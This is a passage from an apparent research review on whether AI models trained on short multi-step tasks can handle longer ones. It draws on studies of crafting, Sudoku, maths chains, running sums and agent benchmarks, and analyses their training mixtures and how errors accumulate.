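| All short and middle, 50% of long | 98.2% | 88.1% | 74.8% |

The model trained only on short tasks failed almost all tasks slightly longer than the ones in training. If its accuracy per step stayed constant, 90% success on the short tasks would imply roughly 70 to 80% at seven steps, but it completed only 0.4% of seven-step tasks. A lack of training on the necessary recipes is unlikely to explain this, because short tasks that start from half-finished ingredients can include the recipes for advanced items.

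Adding 5% of the available middle-length tasks to the training data raised the model's pass@8 on middle-length tasks, the proportion it solved in at least one of eight attempts, from 0.83% to 51.88%. The pool of middle-length tasks was smaller than the pool of short ones, so the added examples made up only about 2% of the training data, though this was still around 2,000 complete tasks.

The model improved mostly at the task lengths that Men and colleagues had added to its training data. Even when trained on all the short and middle-length tasks, it had a success rate of 1.7% on long ones. Adding 5% of the long tasks raised pass@8 on long tasks from 2.71% to 11.46%, a much weaker effect than at middle length.

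The full results are less regular than the headline result. Increasing the share of middle-length tasks from 5% to 50% added fewer than four points, and using all of them added another 39. Adding 5% of the long tasks to all the short and middle-length ones cut average success on middle-length tasks from 88% to 42%. Men and colleagues give one result per mixture, so these differences may partly reflect luck in training. The failure after training only on short tasks is too large and consistent across the three crafting domains to attribute to luck, but the exact benefit of adding 5% is uncertain.

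Men and colleagues conclude that the model learned individual recipes without learning to chain them. The study has no correct-prefix test, so its results don't show whether the model started well and made mistakes later or failed on its first turn. Failure on the first turn is plausible because a task with more steps usually has a deeper tree of ingredients, and the model has to work down through that tree in its reasoning before it can choose its first action. A seven-step task may therefore require longer reasoning in a single turn than any of the short tasks, as well as more turns.

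### Bad examples in the training data

Men and colleagues also mixed in examples of poor play, in which the agent skips the reasoning and picks unsuitable materials. The model's average success rate across the three length groups fell from 79% with only good examples to 26% when half were bad. It still completed 68% of short tasks, but only 9% of middle-length ones and 0.9% of long ones. When two-thirds of the examples were bad, it completed about 45% of short tasks and almost none of the longer ones.

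They attribute this pattern to errors that accumulate over a task. Accumulation surely contributes, but if the error rate per step were constant, a 68% success rate on the short tasks would imply roughly 30 to 40% at seven steps, well above the observed 9%. Longer tasks also leave less room for wasted actions within the 20-turn limit.

Another difficulty is that the bad examples contain wrong actions and also lack the reasoning found in the good ones. In a separate experiment without deliberately bad examples, models that learned to act directly scored 39 points lower on middle-length tasks and 46 points lower on long ones than models that learned to reason first. Some of the damage from the bad examples may therefore come from teaching the model not to reason.

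### Comparing the two studies

In both studies, a model could do well on short tasks but fail badly on slightly longer ones, and training on longer examples largely fixed the problem. Performance dropped much more steeply than a constant error rate would predict.

The two studies support different explanations, however. Men and colleagues describe a skill that the crafting model lacks. The four-step model in the study by Nie and colleagues could do sixteen steps once the display changed, so it had much of the necessary skill but couldn't apply it in an unfamiliar prompt. Nobody has tried a similar change of display on the crafting model. A missing skill is also more plausible there because the task is harder. The crafting model has to remember the recipes and plan backwards, while the workflow model only has to choose between two recipes on the page.

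The studies also have complementary gaps. Men and colleagues know everything their model saw in training but measured only whole tasks. Nie and colleagues tested individual steps but trained each copy of the workflow model on a single length, so they can't say whether adding a handful of sixteen-step workflows to the four-step model's training would have fixed its failures. The sixteen-step copy reached 17 of 20 after training on just fifty workflows, which suggests that a pretrained model may need far fewer long examples than the crafting model did.

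### When short examples are enough

Some models can handle tasks far longer than those they were trained on. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) trained models to add numbers of up to five digits and tested them on numbers of up to 1,000 digits. The models learned to imitate written long addition, using a tool that moves a pointer along the digits and reads one at a time. Mamba and an older design, the LSTM, both compress everything they read into a fixed-size memory, and both added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, trained on the same examples but failed to extend the method to longer numbers.

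The paper gives a mathematical argument for how this can work. With the pointer tool, the next action depends only on the model's current state and the symbol under the pointer. There are finitely many combinations of the two, so once the training examples cover nearly all of them, a longer problem contains almost nothing new. This is close to the invariance that Myers and colleagues require for short tasks to be sufficient. The proof uses a simple learner that matches strings against its training data, so it doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find the same solution. One of the transformers that failed could look back only over a limited window of text, so a fixed memory isn't sufficient on its own.

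With the full view, the table workflows lack this property because every completed step adds another table to the prompt. The compact view restores part of it by making step 12 look more like step 2. That would explain why the compact view helped the four-step model so much, although the clue to the right answer could also explain it.

Mamba's advantage was much smaller on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between rods. After training on up to eight discs, the best of ten Mamba runs solved 49% of puzzles with twelve, which require at least 4,095 moves, compared with 255 for eight. The other types of model got no further than eight discs.

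Malach and colleagues also tested a more realistic task, fixing a bug that runs through several files. They trained a transformer and a Mamba model of similar size on codebases of up to sixteen files. The transformer did better on small codebases when both had learned from a capable coding agent's runs. Mamba held up better on codebases larger than any in training, but only after learning from agents that worked interactively, for example by running the code, fixing a few files and running it again. When the agent in the training examples printed every file and then made all the changes at once, Mamba failed on large codebases too.

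### Shortened examples of real tasks

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* keeps the test tasks fixed and varies how much of each example is used for training. The researchers trained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's completed runs on command-line tasks, using the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of each run. On a standard set of command-line tasks with eight attempts each, the four versions succeeded in 78, 97, 111 and 110 attempts, respectively.

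The model trained on the shortest excerpts tended to stop too early, probably because it had seen only early endings. A 4,000-token excerpt includes the end of a run only if the run was short. Still, the model succeeded about 70% as often as the best model, a much smaller drop than in the workflow and crafting studies. The test tasks weren't sorted by required length, and many may have been short enough for the excerpts to cover. Longer excerpts also provided more training material, with training time rising from 10 to 51 hours, so the gain up to 12,000 tokens can't be attributed to length alone.

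Beyond 12,000 tokens, extending selected examples helped more than extending all of them. The researchers first trained a model on short excerpts, then continued training on the later parts of half the runs, choosing those to which the partly trained model assigned the highest probability. The resulting model succeeded in 122 attempts, compared with 110 for a model trained on the full 16,000-token excerpts of every run.

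## Reinforcement learning on short tasks, tested on long ones

Most of the models described so far learned by imitating correct solutions. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on the situations that its own actions lead to, including its mistakes, so it may be better prepared to act on its own. It still practises only on short tasks, however, and the evidence on how it handles longer ones seems contradictory. Kim and colleagues found that agents trained on short tasks could often complete longer ones, while two studies of chained reasoning found that practice on single steps helped very little on long chains.

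### One puzzle at many lengths

Kim and colleagues used Sudoku, web navigation and Rush Hour to vary task length while keeping the decision rules the same. Rush Hour is a sliding-block puzzle in which the player moves vehicles out of the way so that one car can leave the grid.

Sudoku suits this purpose because the number of empty cells sets the task's length. If each action fills one cell, a grid with fifteen empty cells needs fifteen actions. The rule for filling a cell is always that a digit can't appear twice in the same row, column or box.

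The rule may get harder to apply on emptier grids, though. On a nearly full grid, almost every empty cell has only one possible digit, but on an emptier one, more cells have several candidates, and the agent has to search for one it can fill with certainty. *Agentic ESOpt*, which uses a similar Sudoku task, provides some evidence for this. A 27-billion-parameter model with no training on the task solved 86% of puzzles with five empty cells. At the same accuracy per cell, it would have solved 65% of those with fifteen, but it solved 28%. Its accuracy per cell therefore fell even though the rules stayed the same. This doesn't prove that emptier grids are harder, because longer runs could have lowered its accuracy in other ways.

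### Why training breaks down on long tasks

Kim and colleagues attributed unstable training on long tasks to the difficulty of assigning credit and the shortage of successes. Sudoku illustrates both problems. An agent that fills fourteen cells correctly and gets the fifteenth wrong receives the same reward of zero as one that fails from the start. Training then makes all of the first agent's actions less likely, including the fourteen correct ones.

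GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, has the model attempt each task several times and favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, the scores are all equal and the model learns nothing about how to succeed. In *Agentic ESOpt*, a four-billion-parameter model began with a success rate of 64% on five-cell puzzles and 10% on fifteen-cell ones. If all puzzles of a given length were equally hard, eight attempts at a five-cell puzzle would almost never all fail, but eight attempts at a fifteen-cell puzzle would all fail 41% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, all eight attempts would fail 92% of the time.

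The table shows how often the four-billion-parameter model solved the puzzles after training with each of three methods. PPO, another common method, uses a second model to estimate how well a run is going. An evolution strategy makes random changes to the model's weights, scores each altered model on whole tasks, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored best, so it does not have to assign credit to individual actions.

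| Training | 5 empty cells | 10 empty cells | 15 empty cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on Sudoku | 63.5% | 31.3% | 10.4% |
| PPO | 90.6% | 56.3% | 0.0% |
| GRPO (better of two settings) | 85.4% | 67.7% | 40.6% |
| Evolution strategy | 89.6% | 62.5% | 53.1% |

Each length had its own 32 training puzzles and 32 test puzzles, so the experiment doesn't test length extrapolation. With so few puzzles, differences of a few points also mean little. But the model scored 53% on fifteen-cell puzzles after training with the evolution strategy, so a model of this size can learn to solve many of them, while the same model scored zero after PPO. A poor result on long tasks after training on long tasks may therefore be due more to unsuccessful training than to a limit on what the model can do.

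*Elastic Horizon* (2026) found that raising the training step limit beyond a certain point brought no measurable gain in reward, so a higher limit alone doesn't solve the problem.

### How macro actions can help

Kim and colleagues reduced the number of decisions in a task by letting the agent use macro actions, each of which bundles several basic steps, and by dividing the overall goal into subgoals. Both methods made training more stable and improved performance on long tasks. The general idea has a precedent in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from recorded attempts without making any of its own. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* used datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual and found that many algorithms still levelled off well below the best possible performance. It identified task length as the main cause.

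A macro action could raise task success by leaving fewer decisions to get wrong. For example, an agent that fills each Sudoku cell correctly 98% of the time would complete 55% of puzzles with 30 empty cells if it filled one cell at a time and couldn't correct mistakes. If it filled three cells per action and got 98% of these actions right, it would complete 82%. But a three-cell action might be only as reliable as three separate ones, in which case it would be right about 94% of the time and the agent would again complete 55% of puzzles.

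Bundling therefore helps in this way only if it makes the individual cells more accurate. It might, because the agent reads the grid once and works out three connected cells in a single line of thought. But it might also make them less accurate, because the agent commits to the other two cells before seeing the result of the first.

Macro actions could also help by improving training. Shorter runs succeed more often and show more clearly which actions were good, so the model may learn the puzzle better. If its accuracy on single cells rose from 98% to 99.5%, it would complete 86% of the 30-cell puzzles even when filling one cell at a time.

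An experimenter can separate the two effects by training one model with macro actions and another with single actions, then testing both with single actions. If the first model still does better, training must have improved its step accuracy, because both models make the same number of decisions in the test. If its advantage disappears, the benefit may have come entirely from making fewer decisions, or the model may have learned the puzzle well but done badly in an unfamiliar format, as the workflow models of Nie and colleagues did when the display changed.

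At the other extreme, a single macro action could fill the whole grid. A model that succeeds this way can solve the puzzle, so if it fails when filling one cell at a time, the failure comes from having to act over many turns.

Kim and colleagues describe horizon reduction as "related to" stronger generalization. That wording is suitably cautious, since a higher success rate on long tasks could come from either horizon reduction or stronger generalization.

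### Success at lengths never trained

Kim and colleagues found that agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer ones without further training. They call this "horizon generalization" and found more of it in models trained with fewer decisions per task. Myers and colleagues had already used the term in 2025 for agents that reach distant goals after learning to reach nearby ones.

The result is less surprising for puzzles like these than it would be for most tasks, because partly solving a long puzzle leaves a shorter one. Suppose a model was trained on Sudokus with 15 empty cells and is tested on one with 30. If it fills the first 15 cells without mistakes and sees only the current grid, the rest is a puzzle of the length it was trained on. Only the first half is new, because the grid is emptier than any in training. Similarly, each good move in Rush Hour leaves a position that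 needs fewer moves to solve.

In a long table workflow, an agent moves further from its training with every step, as finished tables accumulate. In a long Sudoku, it has to get through the unfamiliar part first and then returns to the kind of positions it trained on. This may be one reason why training on short tasks often carried over to longer puzzles but failed badly on longer workflows.

Macro actions also make "longer" ambiguous. Suppose a model trains on puzzles with 10 empty cells, filling one cell per turn, and then attempts puzzles with 30 empty cells, filling three per turn. It fills three times as many cells but still takes ten turns. Solving the larger puzzles would be evidence that it can handle emptier grids, but a convincing test of whether it can act for longer than it did in training would need more turns as well as more cells.

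Keeping the decision rules the same also limits the conclusion to tasks that use those rules. Some Sudoku puzzles require techniques that easier ones don't, such as ruling out a digit by comparing several rows at once. An agent could solve every longer puzzle of the kind it was trained on and still fail a shorter one that requires a new technique.

### Chains of maths problems

Motwani and colleagues give exact figures for chains of maths problems longer than those used in training, but these tasks involve no environment. The model works through the whole chain in a single reply, so it receives no tool results along the way and nothing rejects a wrong step.

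One model trained in stages, first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. Another model trained only on single problems and used as much computation as all five stages together. The table shows the percentage of chains that each model solved.

| Longest chain in training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
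| 1, equal computation | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 85.9 | 56.2 | 28.6 | 12.1 | 6.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 84.9 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 15.6 | 8.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 85.5 | 57.1 | 40.1 | 18.2 | 9.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

Training on short chains helped with longer ones. After training on chains of up to three, the model scored 8.6% on chains of five, compared with 3.6% before training. Two more training stages, including one on chains of five, raised this only to 9.8%, so most of the improvement came before the model had practised any chain that long.

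The model still rarely succeeded at the greatest lengths. Its 2.2% accuracy at length eight is an improvement over zero, but it amounts to about nine correct answers, since the test sets, judging from the percentages, contained a few hundred chains.

Part of the improvement on longer chains also comes from doing better on their early problems. After training on chains of up to three problems, the model solved three-problem chains 1.9 times as often as before. Even if it had not improved beyond the third problem, its success on longer chains should have risen by a factor of about 1.9, because more attempts would reach the fourth problem without an error. The actual factors were 2.3 for chains of four and 2.4 for chains of five. Improvement on the untrained part of the chain therefore added only 20 to 30%, which could be partly luck with test sets of this size. The calculation is approximate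 because the chains of different lengths contained different problems.

Even so, this kind of improvement can help training. The model's success rate on chains of four rose from 6.7% to 15.6% before it had trained on any chains of that length, so more of its attempts at the next stage would earn a reward. Motwani and colleagues argue mathematically that the number of attempts needed per update grows in proportion to chain length with such a curriculum, but exponentially when training directly on the longest chains. They assume that practice on shorter chains doesn't improve the skills needed at greater depth, which fits the small remainder above fairly well.

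Including chains in the training data wasn't enough to improve performance on them. With the same total computation, a model trained on a random mixture of lengths one to five solved only 12.7% of two-problem chains, down from 35.1% before training. Another, trained only on five-problem chains, fell from 3.6% to 1.5% at that length. The order of training mattered a great deal, but the numbers of short and long chains didn't have to be equal. In a further experiment, training on somewhat more short chains and fewer long ones worked about as well, though it took more computation.

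### Did training create a new ability?

Motwani and colleagues claim that the staged training taught the model something new. They test this with pass@128, which allows 128 attempts at each chain. They note that in earlier research, models trained by reinforcement learning lost their advantage on such measures because the untrained models could solve the same problems given enough attempts. That finding suggests the training made models more reliable without extending what they could do.

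On chains of six, seven and eight problems, the model trained in stages stayed well ahead of the untrained model at 128 attempts, but a model trained on single problems did not.

This is good evidence that the staged training improved performance on chains longer than any it had included. It is weaker evidence for a new ability, because success was so rare. If the untrained model solved each chain once in 1,000 attempts and the trained model solved it twenty times in 1,000, they would solve 12% and 92% of chains when given 128 attempts at each. The untrained model would also reach 92% with about 2,560 attempts, so training would have made an existing ability twenty times as reliable rather than created a new one. That improvement could matter more in practice than whether the ability was new.

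The model also improved on harder mathematics. Its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after standard training on single problems. Competition problems require more reasoning steps than school exercises, but nobody has counted the steps, and the problems are also harder in other ways. The improvement is therefore evidence of transfer to harder problems, but length extrapolation may explain only part of it.

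### Single operations and chains of operations

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared practice on single steps with practice on chains more directly. It used five data structures, including simple lists and search trees. In an "atomic" task, the model carries out one operation on a given structure. For example, it might insert 4 at position 2 in the list 1, 2, 3 (counting positions from zero), which gives 1, 2, 4, 3. In a "compound" task, the model carries out several operations in a row. It might make the same insertion, then delete the item at position 0, insert 5 at position 1, and report the final list, which is 2, 5, 4, 3. As in the maths chains, the model has to keep track of every intermediate result itself.

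One copy of a four-billion-parameter model trained on atomic tasks and another on compound tasks. Both trained for the same number of steps and were rewarded only for a correct final answer. Training covered lengths 5 to 10, and testing went up to 30. Length means the number of operations in a compound task but the size of the structure in an atomic task, so the atomic copy never practised more than one operation at a time.

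When every operation was an insertion, atomic training improved performance on single insertions but only marginally on chains, while compound training improved both. When the chains mixed insertions with deletions, atomic training helped little or not at all on compound tasks. Compound training still helped substantially on those tasks, and when tested on single operations it did about as well as atomic training. He and colleagues found the same pattern in two other models, with seven and eight billion parameters. A pilot study on tool-calling benchmarks gave preliminary evidence that the pattern extends to more practical tasks.

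If the error rate per operation were constant, even a modest improvement on single operations would noticeably raise success on long chains. For example, raising accuracy from 98% to 99% would raise success over 30 operations from 55% to 74%. Atomic training brought no such gain, so accuracy on an isolated operation must be a poor guide to accuracy on the same operation within a chain.

Accuracy may have fallen on longer tasks because the structure grows as the model inserts more items, which makes later operations harder. The atomic tests partly test this explanation, because they also used structures larger than those in training. Accuracy fell much less on these tests than on compound tasks of increasing length, so the size of the structure can't explain most of the decline. In compound tasks, the model also had to keep track of the structure in its own writing, where one early mistake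 could make every later step wrong.

The largest difference appeared in building a segment tree, which stores summaries of different sections of a list. The model has to calculate several results separately and combine them later, rather than follow a simple chain of steps. Every version of the model was nearly perfect on the individual operations. On the full task, the accuracy of the model with atomic training soon fell to almost zero as length increased. The model with compound training did much better, but its accuracy also dropped sharply.

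This comparison isn't entirely fair to atomic training. Reinforcement learning of this kind learns from differences between successful and unsuccessful attempts, so a model that already succeeds almost every time has almost nothing to learn from. The segment-tree result shows that competence at single operations isn't enough for the full task, but not that improving at them further wouldn't help. The tests on inserting items are more informative, because atomic training did improve the model there.

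He and colleagues also trained a model to imitate worked solutions generated by a program. It did well at the training lengths but much worse on longer problems, where the model trained with reinforcement learning held up better. Models trained by imitation also declined steeply in the workflow and crafting studies. The imitation model had to reproduce a fixed template, while a model that learns by trial and error can settle on its own way of keeping track of the data. The advantage of reinforcement learning may therefore depend partly on the template.

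### Why short tasks were enough in one study only

"Short" meant different things in these studies. The atomic tasks required one operation each, whereas even an easy Sudoku normally has several empty cells, so an agent trained on short puzzles still learns to continue from the results of its earlier actions. Results on the maths chains suggest that this kind of practice matters. Training on single problems left success on four-problem chains at 6.7%, despite using as much computation as the full five-stage programme. A model trained on chains of up to two problems reached 12.1%. All three studies found improvement on longer tasks when training included some chaining.

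The amount of practice is a weaker explanation. Each compound task in He and colleagues' study contained five to ten operations, so that model practised many more operations in the same number of training steps. But in the maths study, the model trained on single problems had plenty of additional training and still gained almost nothing on chains. Its accuracy on single problems, however, rose only from 82.8% to 86.8%. Even if that improvement had carried over perfectly, success on chains of five would have risen from 3.6% to only about 4.5%, which would be hard to distinguish from the 3.9% observed. The maths study therefore shows that more single-problem practice was an inefficient way to improve long chains, but it leaves open whether a large improvement on single problems would help.

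The tasks also differ in where intermediate results are kept. In an interactive Sudoku, the environment can keep the grid and show it to the agent before each move. The models working on maths problems and data structures had to track intermediate results in their own text. Practice on isolated operations doesn't teach a model to do this, because each task starts from a correct structure and ends after one change. Training on short Sudoku puzzles may be enough for longer ones because even the longer ones require little of this tracking.

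Agents can fail on longer tasks even when the environment keeps track of the state. In the workflow study, software held all the tables, but the four-step model still failed on longer tasks, probably because the display was unfamiliar. Extrapolation seems easiest when the agent has little to remember and each new situation looks like one from training.

The format of actions may also affect how well an agent handles longer tasks. Macro actions reduce the number of turns, but training still involves chaining steps. To fill three connected cells in one action, an agent may need to work out the first before the second, so it practises a short chain within a single reply. A model trained this way could therefore learn to combine steps even though its training runs contain few turns. Atomic training, by contrast, shortens the task by removing the chain.

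Running the data-structure tasks in an environment that shows the updated structure after every operation would help to decide between these explanations. If atomic training were then enough for long chains, the original failure would have come mainly from having to track the state. If the model still failed after a few operations, it would also need practice at acting in sequence.

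## Lengthening tasks for ready-made models

Outsiders rarely know the length of the tasks a ready-made model was trained on, but these models are much stronger than most models in the training experiments, and they are the ones people use. The main difficulty in testing them on longer tasks is adding steps without making each step harder.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues designed their running-sum task so that a model needs neither knowledge nor a plan. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to the total. For example:

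| Turn | Word | Number in the dictionary | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 |

Sinha and colleagues tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and Google's Gemma 3 family. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task success within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which is too high for a model that was almost perfect on the first turn. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. The researchers planted errors in the history and found that the models' earlier mistakes caused part of this fall.

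Models were nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they received each number directly but had to keep a running total, they did better than on the full task but still slowly got worse. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the hard part is keeping track of the total while also looking up numbers.

The steps aren't quite identical, because the total tends to drift away from zero and later additions therefore involve larger numbers. The total's typical size is about 220 after 15 turns and 570 after 100. This seems unlikely to explain much of a decline that begins within 15 turns. Badly formatted answers may matter more, since they also count as errors. Sinha and colleagues put their share at around 10% and don't consider them the main cause, but that is a lot when one error fails the whole run. Qwen3-8B, for example, sometimes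 wrote whole calculations such as "39 + 51 = 90" where the instructions allowed only the result.

Within each family, larger models lasted for more turns, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on the first turn. This may be because larger models contain redundant circuits that cancel out each other's errors. Sinha and colleagues imitated this by taking a majority vote over many answers from a 12-billion-parameter model, but it improved only slightly. Each family had at most four sizes, too few to show whether the benefit of size continues at the same rate.

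### Many steps in one turn

A separate experiment gave models a whole list of words in one turn and asked for the total. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models managed more than six words, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters. Models that reasoned before answering did far better:

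| Model | Longest list at 80% success |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words |
| Grok 4 | 384 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words |

These results are from 2025, and the developers have since released several newer generations of models. If the error rate were constant, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini's about one in 540. Each length had only 20 to 50 trials, so the small difference between Claude and Grok may be due to chance, but GPT-5's fivefold lead probably isn't.

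A model that can add 2,176 numbers in one reply won't necessarily stay accurate for 2,176 turns. When Sinha and colleagues split a fixed number of steps into different numbers of turns, Qwen3-32B did poorly with many simple turns, while Gemma 3 12B did best with either very many turns or very few. So even for a task this simple, no single number can describe the length a model can handle.

Sinha and colleagues also point out that a high score on their test wouldn't prove that a model can carry out many steps one after another. Numbers can be added in any order, so a transformer could in principle learn to add a whole list in parallel, using a fixed number of layers. The multi-turn version avoids this problem because the model receives each word only after answering the previous turn.

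To test a less parallel task, they replaced the numbers with two-by-two matrices and asked the models to multiply them. Computer scientists generally believe that a fixed number of layers can't do all the work of multiplying a long chain of matrices. Similarly, no model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but the models managed much longer chains with it.

This is a good reply to the objection about parallel addition, but it makes the effect of length harder to isolate. The matrix entries lie between −9 and 9, and the product's entries gain roughly three digits for every four matrices. After twenty matrices they typically have about fifteen digits, so later multiplications are much harder than early ones. Keeping only the remainder after dividing by a small number would prevent this growth.

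### A failure to reason or to carry out a plan?

A few months before the running-sum study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by Apple researchers, started a dispute about similar failures. The researchers compared models that reason at length with standard versions of the same models on four kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, and increased the number of discs, blocks or other pieces. The standard models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both scored zero on large ones.

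Apple (2025) concludes that reasoning models have limits in exact computation, fail to use explicit algorithms and reason inconsistently across puzzles. ITPro reports that the collapse occurred even when the prompt contained a solution algorithm. According to Slashdot's *Apple Researchers Challenge AI Reasoning Claims With Controlled Puzzle Tests*, the models also put in less effort as the puzzles became very hard, despite being well below their output limits.

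Sinha and colleagues instead interpret these results as failures only of execution. They argue that the models had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves. Their running-sum experiment shows that execution errors are enough to make success collapse, but it can't show that such errors caused the collapse in Apple's puzzles. The result with the algorithm in the prompt is better evidence, because giving the models a plan should have helped if they had mainly lacked one.

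Execution errors don't explain every failure, though. According to Slashdot, some models managed sequences of 100 moves in one puzzle but failed after five in another. Small errors have little room to accumulate in five moves, so the second puzzle probably also required planning that the models couldn't do.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply to Apple's paper, argues that some of the puzzles had no solution, in which case a score of zero doesn't measure reasoning. It also argues that some failures reflected limits on output and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The reply credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.

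Output limits most plausibly explain failures on very large puzzles. A fifteen-disc Tower of Hanoi needs at least 32,767 moves, which would take more than 300,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. Ten discs need only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, so output limits are a less convincing explanation for failures at that size.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, whom Dubach quotes in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, objects that the puzzles mostly test "computer-like algorithm-following" and that eight-disc and ten-disc towers aren't comparable. A model might write out the 255 moves for eight discs but look for a shortcut when ten discs require 1,023. It would then be attempting a different task, which could also explain why the models' effort fell.

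The two sides partly disagree about whether following a known procedure counts as reasoning. The distinction matters to an agent's developer because a program can reliably carry out a known procedure but can't easily supply a missing plan. The *Comment* recommends accepting other forms of solution. For the Tower of Hanoi, a short program that prints the moves would show that a model knows the method, but not that it could make a thousand moves itself.

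### Losing track of the state

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, ICML 2026) reports a similar decline on another puzzle. The model must rearrange a list of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbouring items. The puzzles require between 1 and 60 swaps. Any sequence of swaps that ends in exactly the right order counts as a success, even if it is longer than necessary.

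GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that required ten swaps, 34% of those that required thirty, and fewer than 10% of those that required more than fifty. If its error rate per step were constant, it would have solved 47% at thirty swaps and 29% at fifty. Guo and colleagues fit GPT-4o's results with an error rate that starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. Across twelve models, the length at which a model solved half the puzzles ranged from 19 to 31 swaps.

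However, longer puzzles also have more items on average. Eight items never need more than 28 swaps, so every puzzle above that length has 12 or 16 items. The model also has to find the swaps itself, unlike in the running-sum task. Finding them may not be very hard, because repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order always works, but a model has to recognise this and do it consistently.

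Guo and colleagues separated tracking from planning more clearly by comparing the arrangements a model wrote down with those its own swaps would have produced. A bad plan alone couldn't lower this score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap fell from 0.83 at a depth of five swaps to 0.04 at fifty, so the models lost track of the state. But the drop doesn't prove that errors became more frequent, because one wrong arrangement usually makes all the following ones wrong too.

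Guo and colleagues argue that transformers face an architectural limit. Transformers retrieve earlier text through a mechanism called attention, which becomes more diffuse as the reasoning gets longer. However, they estimate that the measured increase in diffuseness would account for only about 11% of the rise in the error rate. They attribute the rest to weaker attention to the relevant text, which they didn't measure separately.

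Their other main evidence is that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 worked solutions improved its performance by only 0.9 percentage points on puzzles longer than twenty swaps. They acknowledge that larger models and datasets might give a different result. In the workflow study, a much smaller model learned sixteen-step tasks, so a failure to improve on one puzzle is weak evidence for a general limit. Sinha and colleagues say their own results describe current models and might change with further training.

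Access to an exact solver raised success on the longer puzzles from 17–42%, depending on the model, to 76–94%. The solver finds the swaps as well as tracking the list, so the gain can't be attributed to better tracking alone. In their conference slides, Guo and colleagues recommend handing exact work to a tool by default after about 20 steps. This is sensible where a reliable tool exists, whether or not the models' architecture causes the limit. One of the three researchers works for AI companies that may have a commercial interest in tool use, though the companies didn't fund the study.

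### Lengthening more realistic tasks

In April 2026, Wang and colleagues published HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated two-armed robot. They inserted extra steps into the operating-system and database tasks, and joined separate tasks for the websites and the robot. They collected more than 3,100 runs on over 700 tasks, using GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet.

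Success on operating-system and database tasks held up at moderate levels for the first few extensions before it dropped sharply. On websites it collapsed after very few. The robot tasks showed the steepest early decline:

| Length of robot task | GPT-5 models | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Second | 40.7% | 25.9% |
| Third | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Longest | 7.4% | 3.7% |

If a task of the second length were equivalent to two tasks of the first, the GPT-5 models should have completed about 86% of the tasks at the second length. The percentages are consistent with nine tasks at each length and three attempts per task, so they are imprecise, but the first drop is far too large to be due to chance.

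It may have little to do with acting over many turns, though. The model wrote the robot's whole plan in advance and the simulator carried it out, so the model couldn't look again after a failed grasp or correct the plan along the way. In one failed run, the plan sent an arm to pick up a second cube while it was still holding the first. This mistake can't happen in a task with only one cube, so joining tasks added a new problem as well as more steps.

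On the websites, joining tasks also required the agent to remember answers and keep track of which parts it had completed. One agent had to find the total of a customer's latest cancelled order as part of a longer task. It found the total, $365.42, but browsed video games before reporting it. It later returned to the orders, left again, and repeated this until it reached the limit of 60 steps. If the question about the order had been the whole task, the agent would have been finished once it found the total.

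The points of collapse are also hard to compare, because HORIZON's curves show the number of extensions rather than required steps. An extension typically adds one or two permission checks to an operating-system task and perhaps two or three filters to a database query. On websites it adds an entire task, which could require eight or more actions. An agent that fails after two extensions on a website may therefore have handled more steps than one that still succeeds after four in an operating system.

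One of the paper's definitions of the extension level also counts decision points. An instruction such as "if A holds, do B, otherwise do C" requires the agent to check a condition and choose a branch. Adding branches changes the kind of decision the agent makes, so a drop in success can't be attributed to length alone.

Wang and colleagues say they controlled for other differences by using nested task sets, where each longer set contains all the shorter tasks plus new ones. But the new tasks may still be harder or different in kind, and keeping the shorter tasks only dilutes the effect of the new ones. If a set has ten tasks with a 90% success rate and ten longer ones with a 30% rate, the overall rate is 60%, which is not the rate for either group. Zhao's paired-length experiments avoid this dilution.

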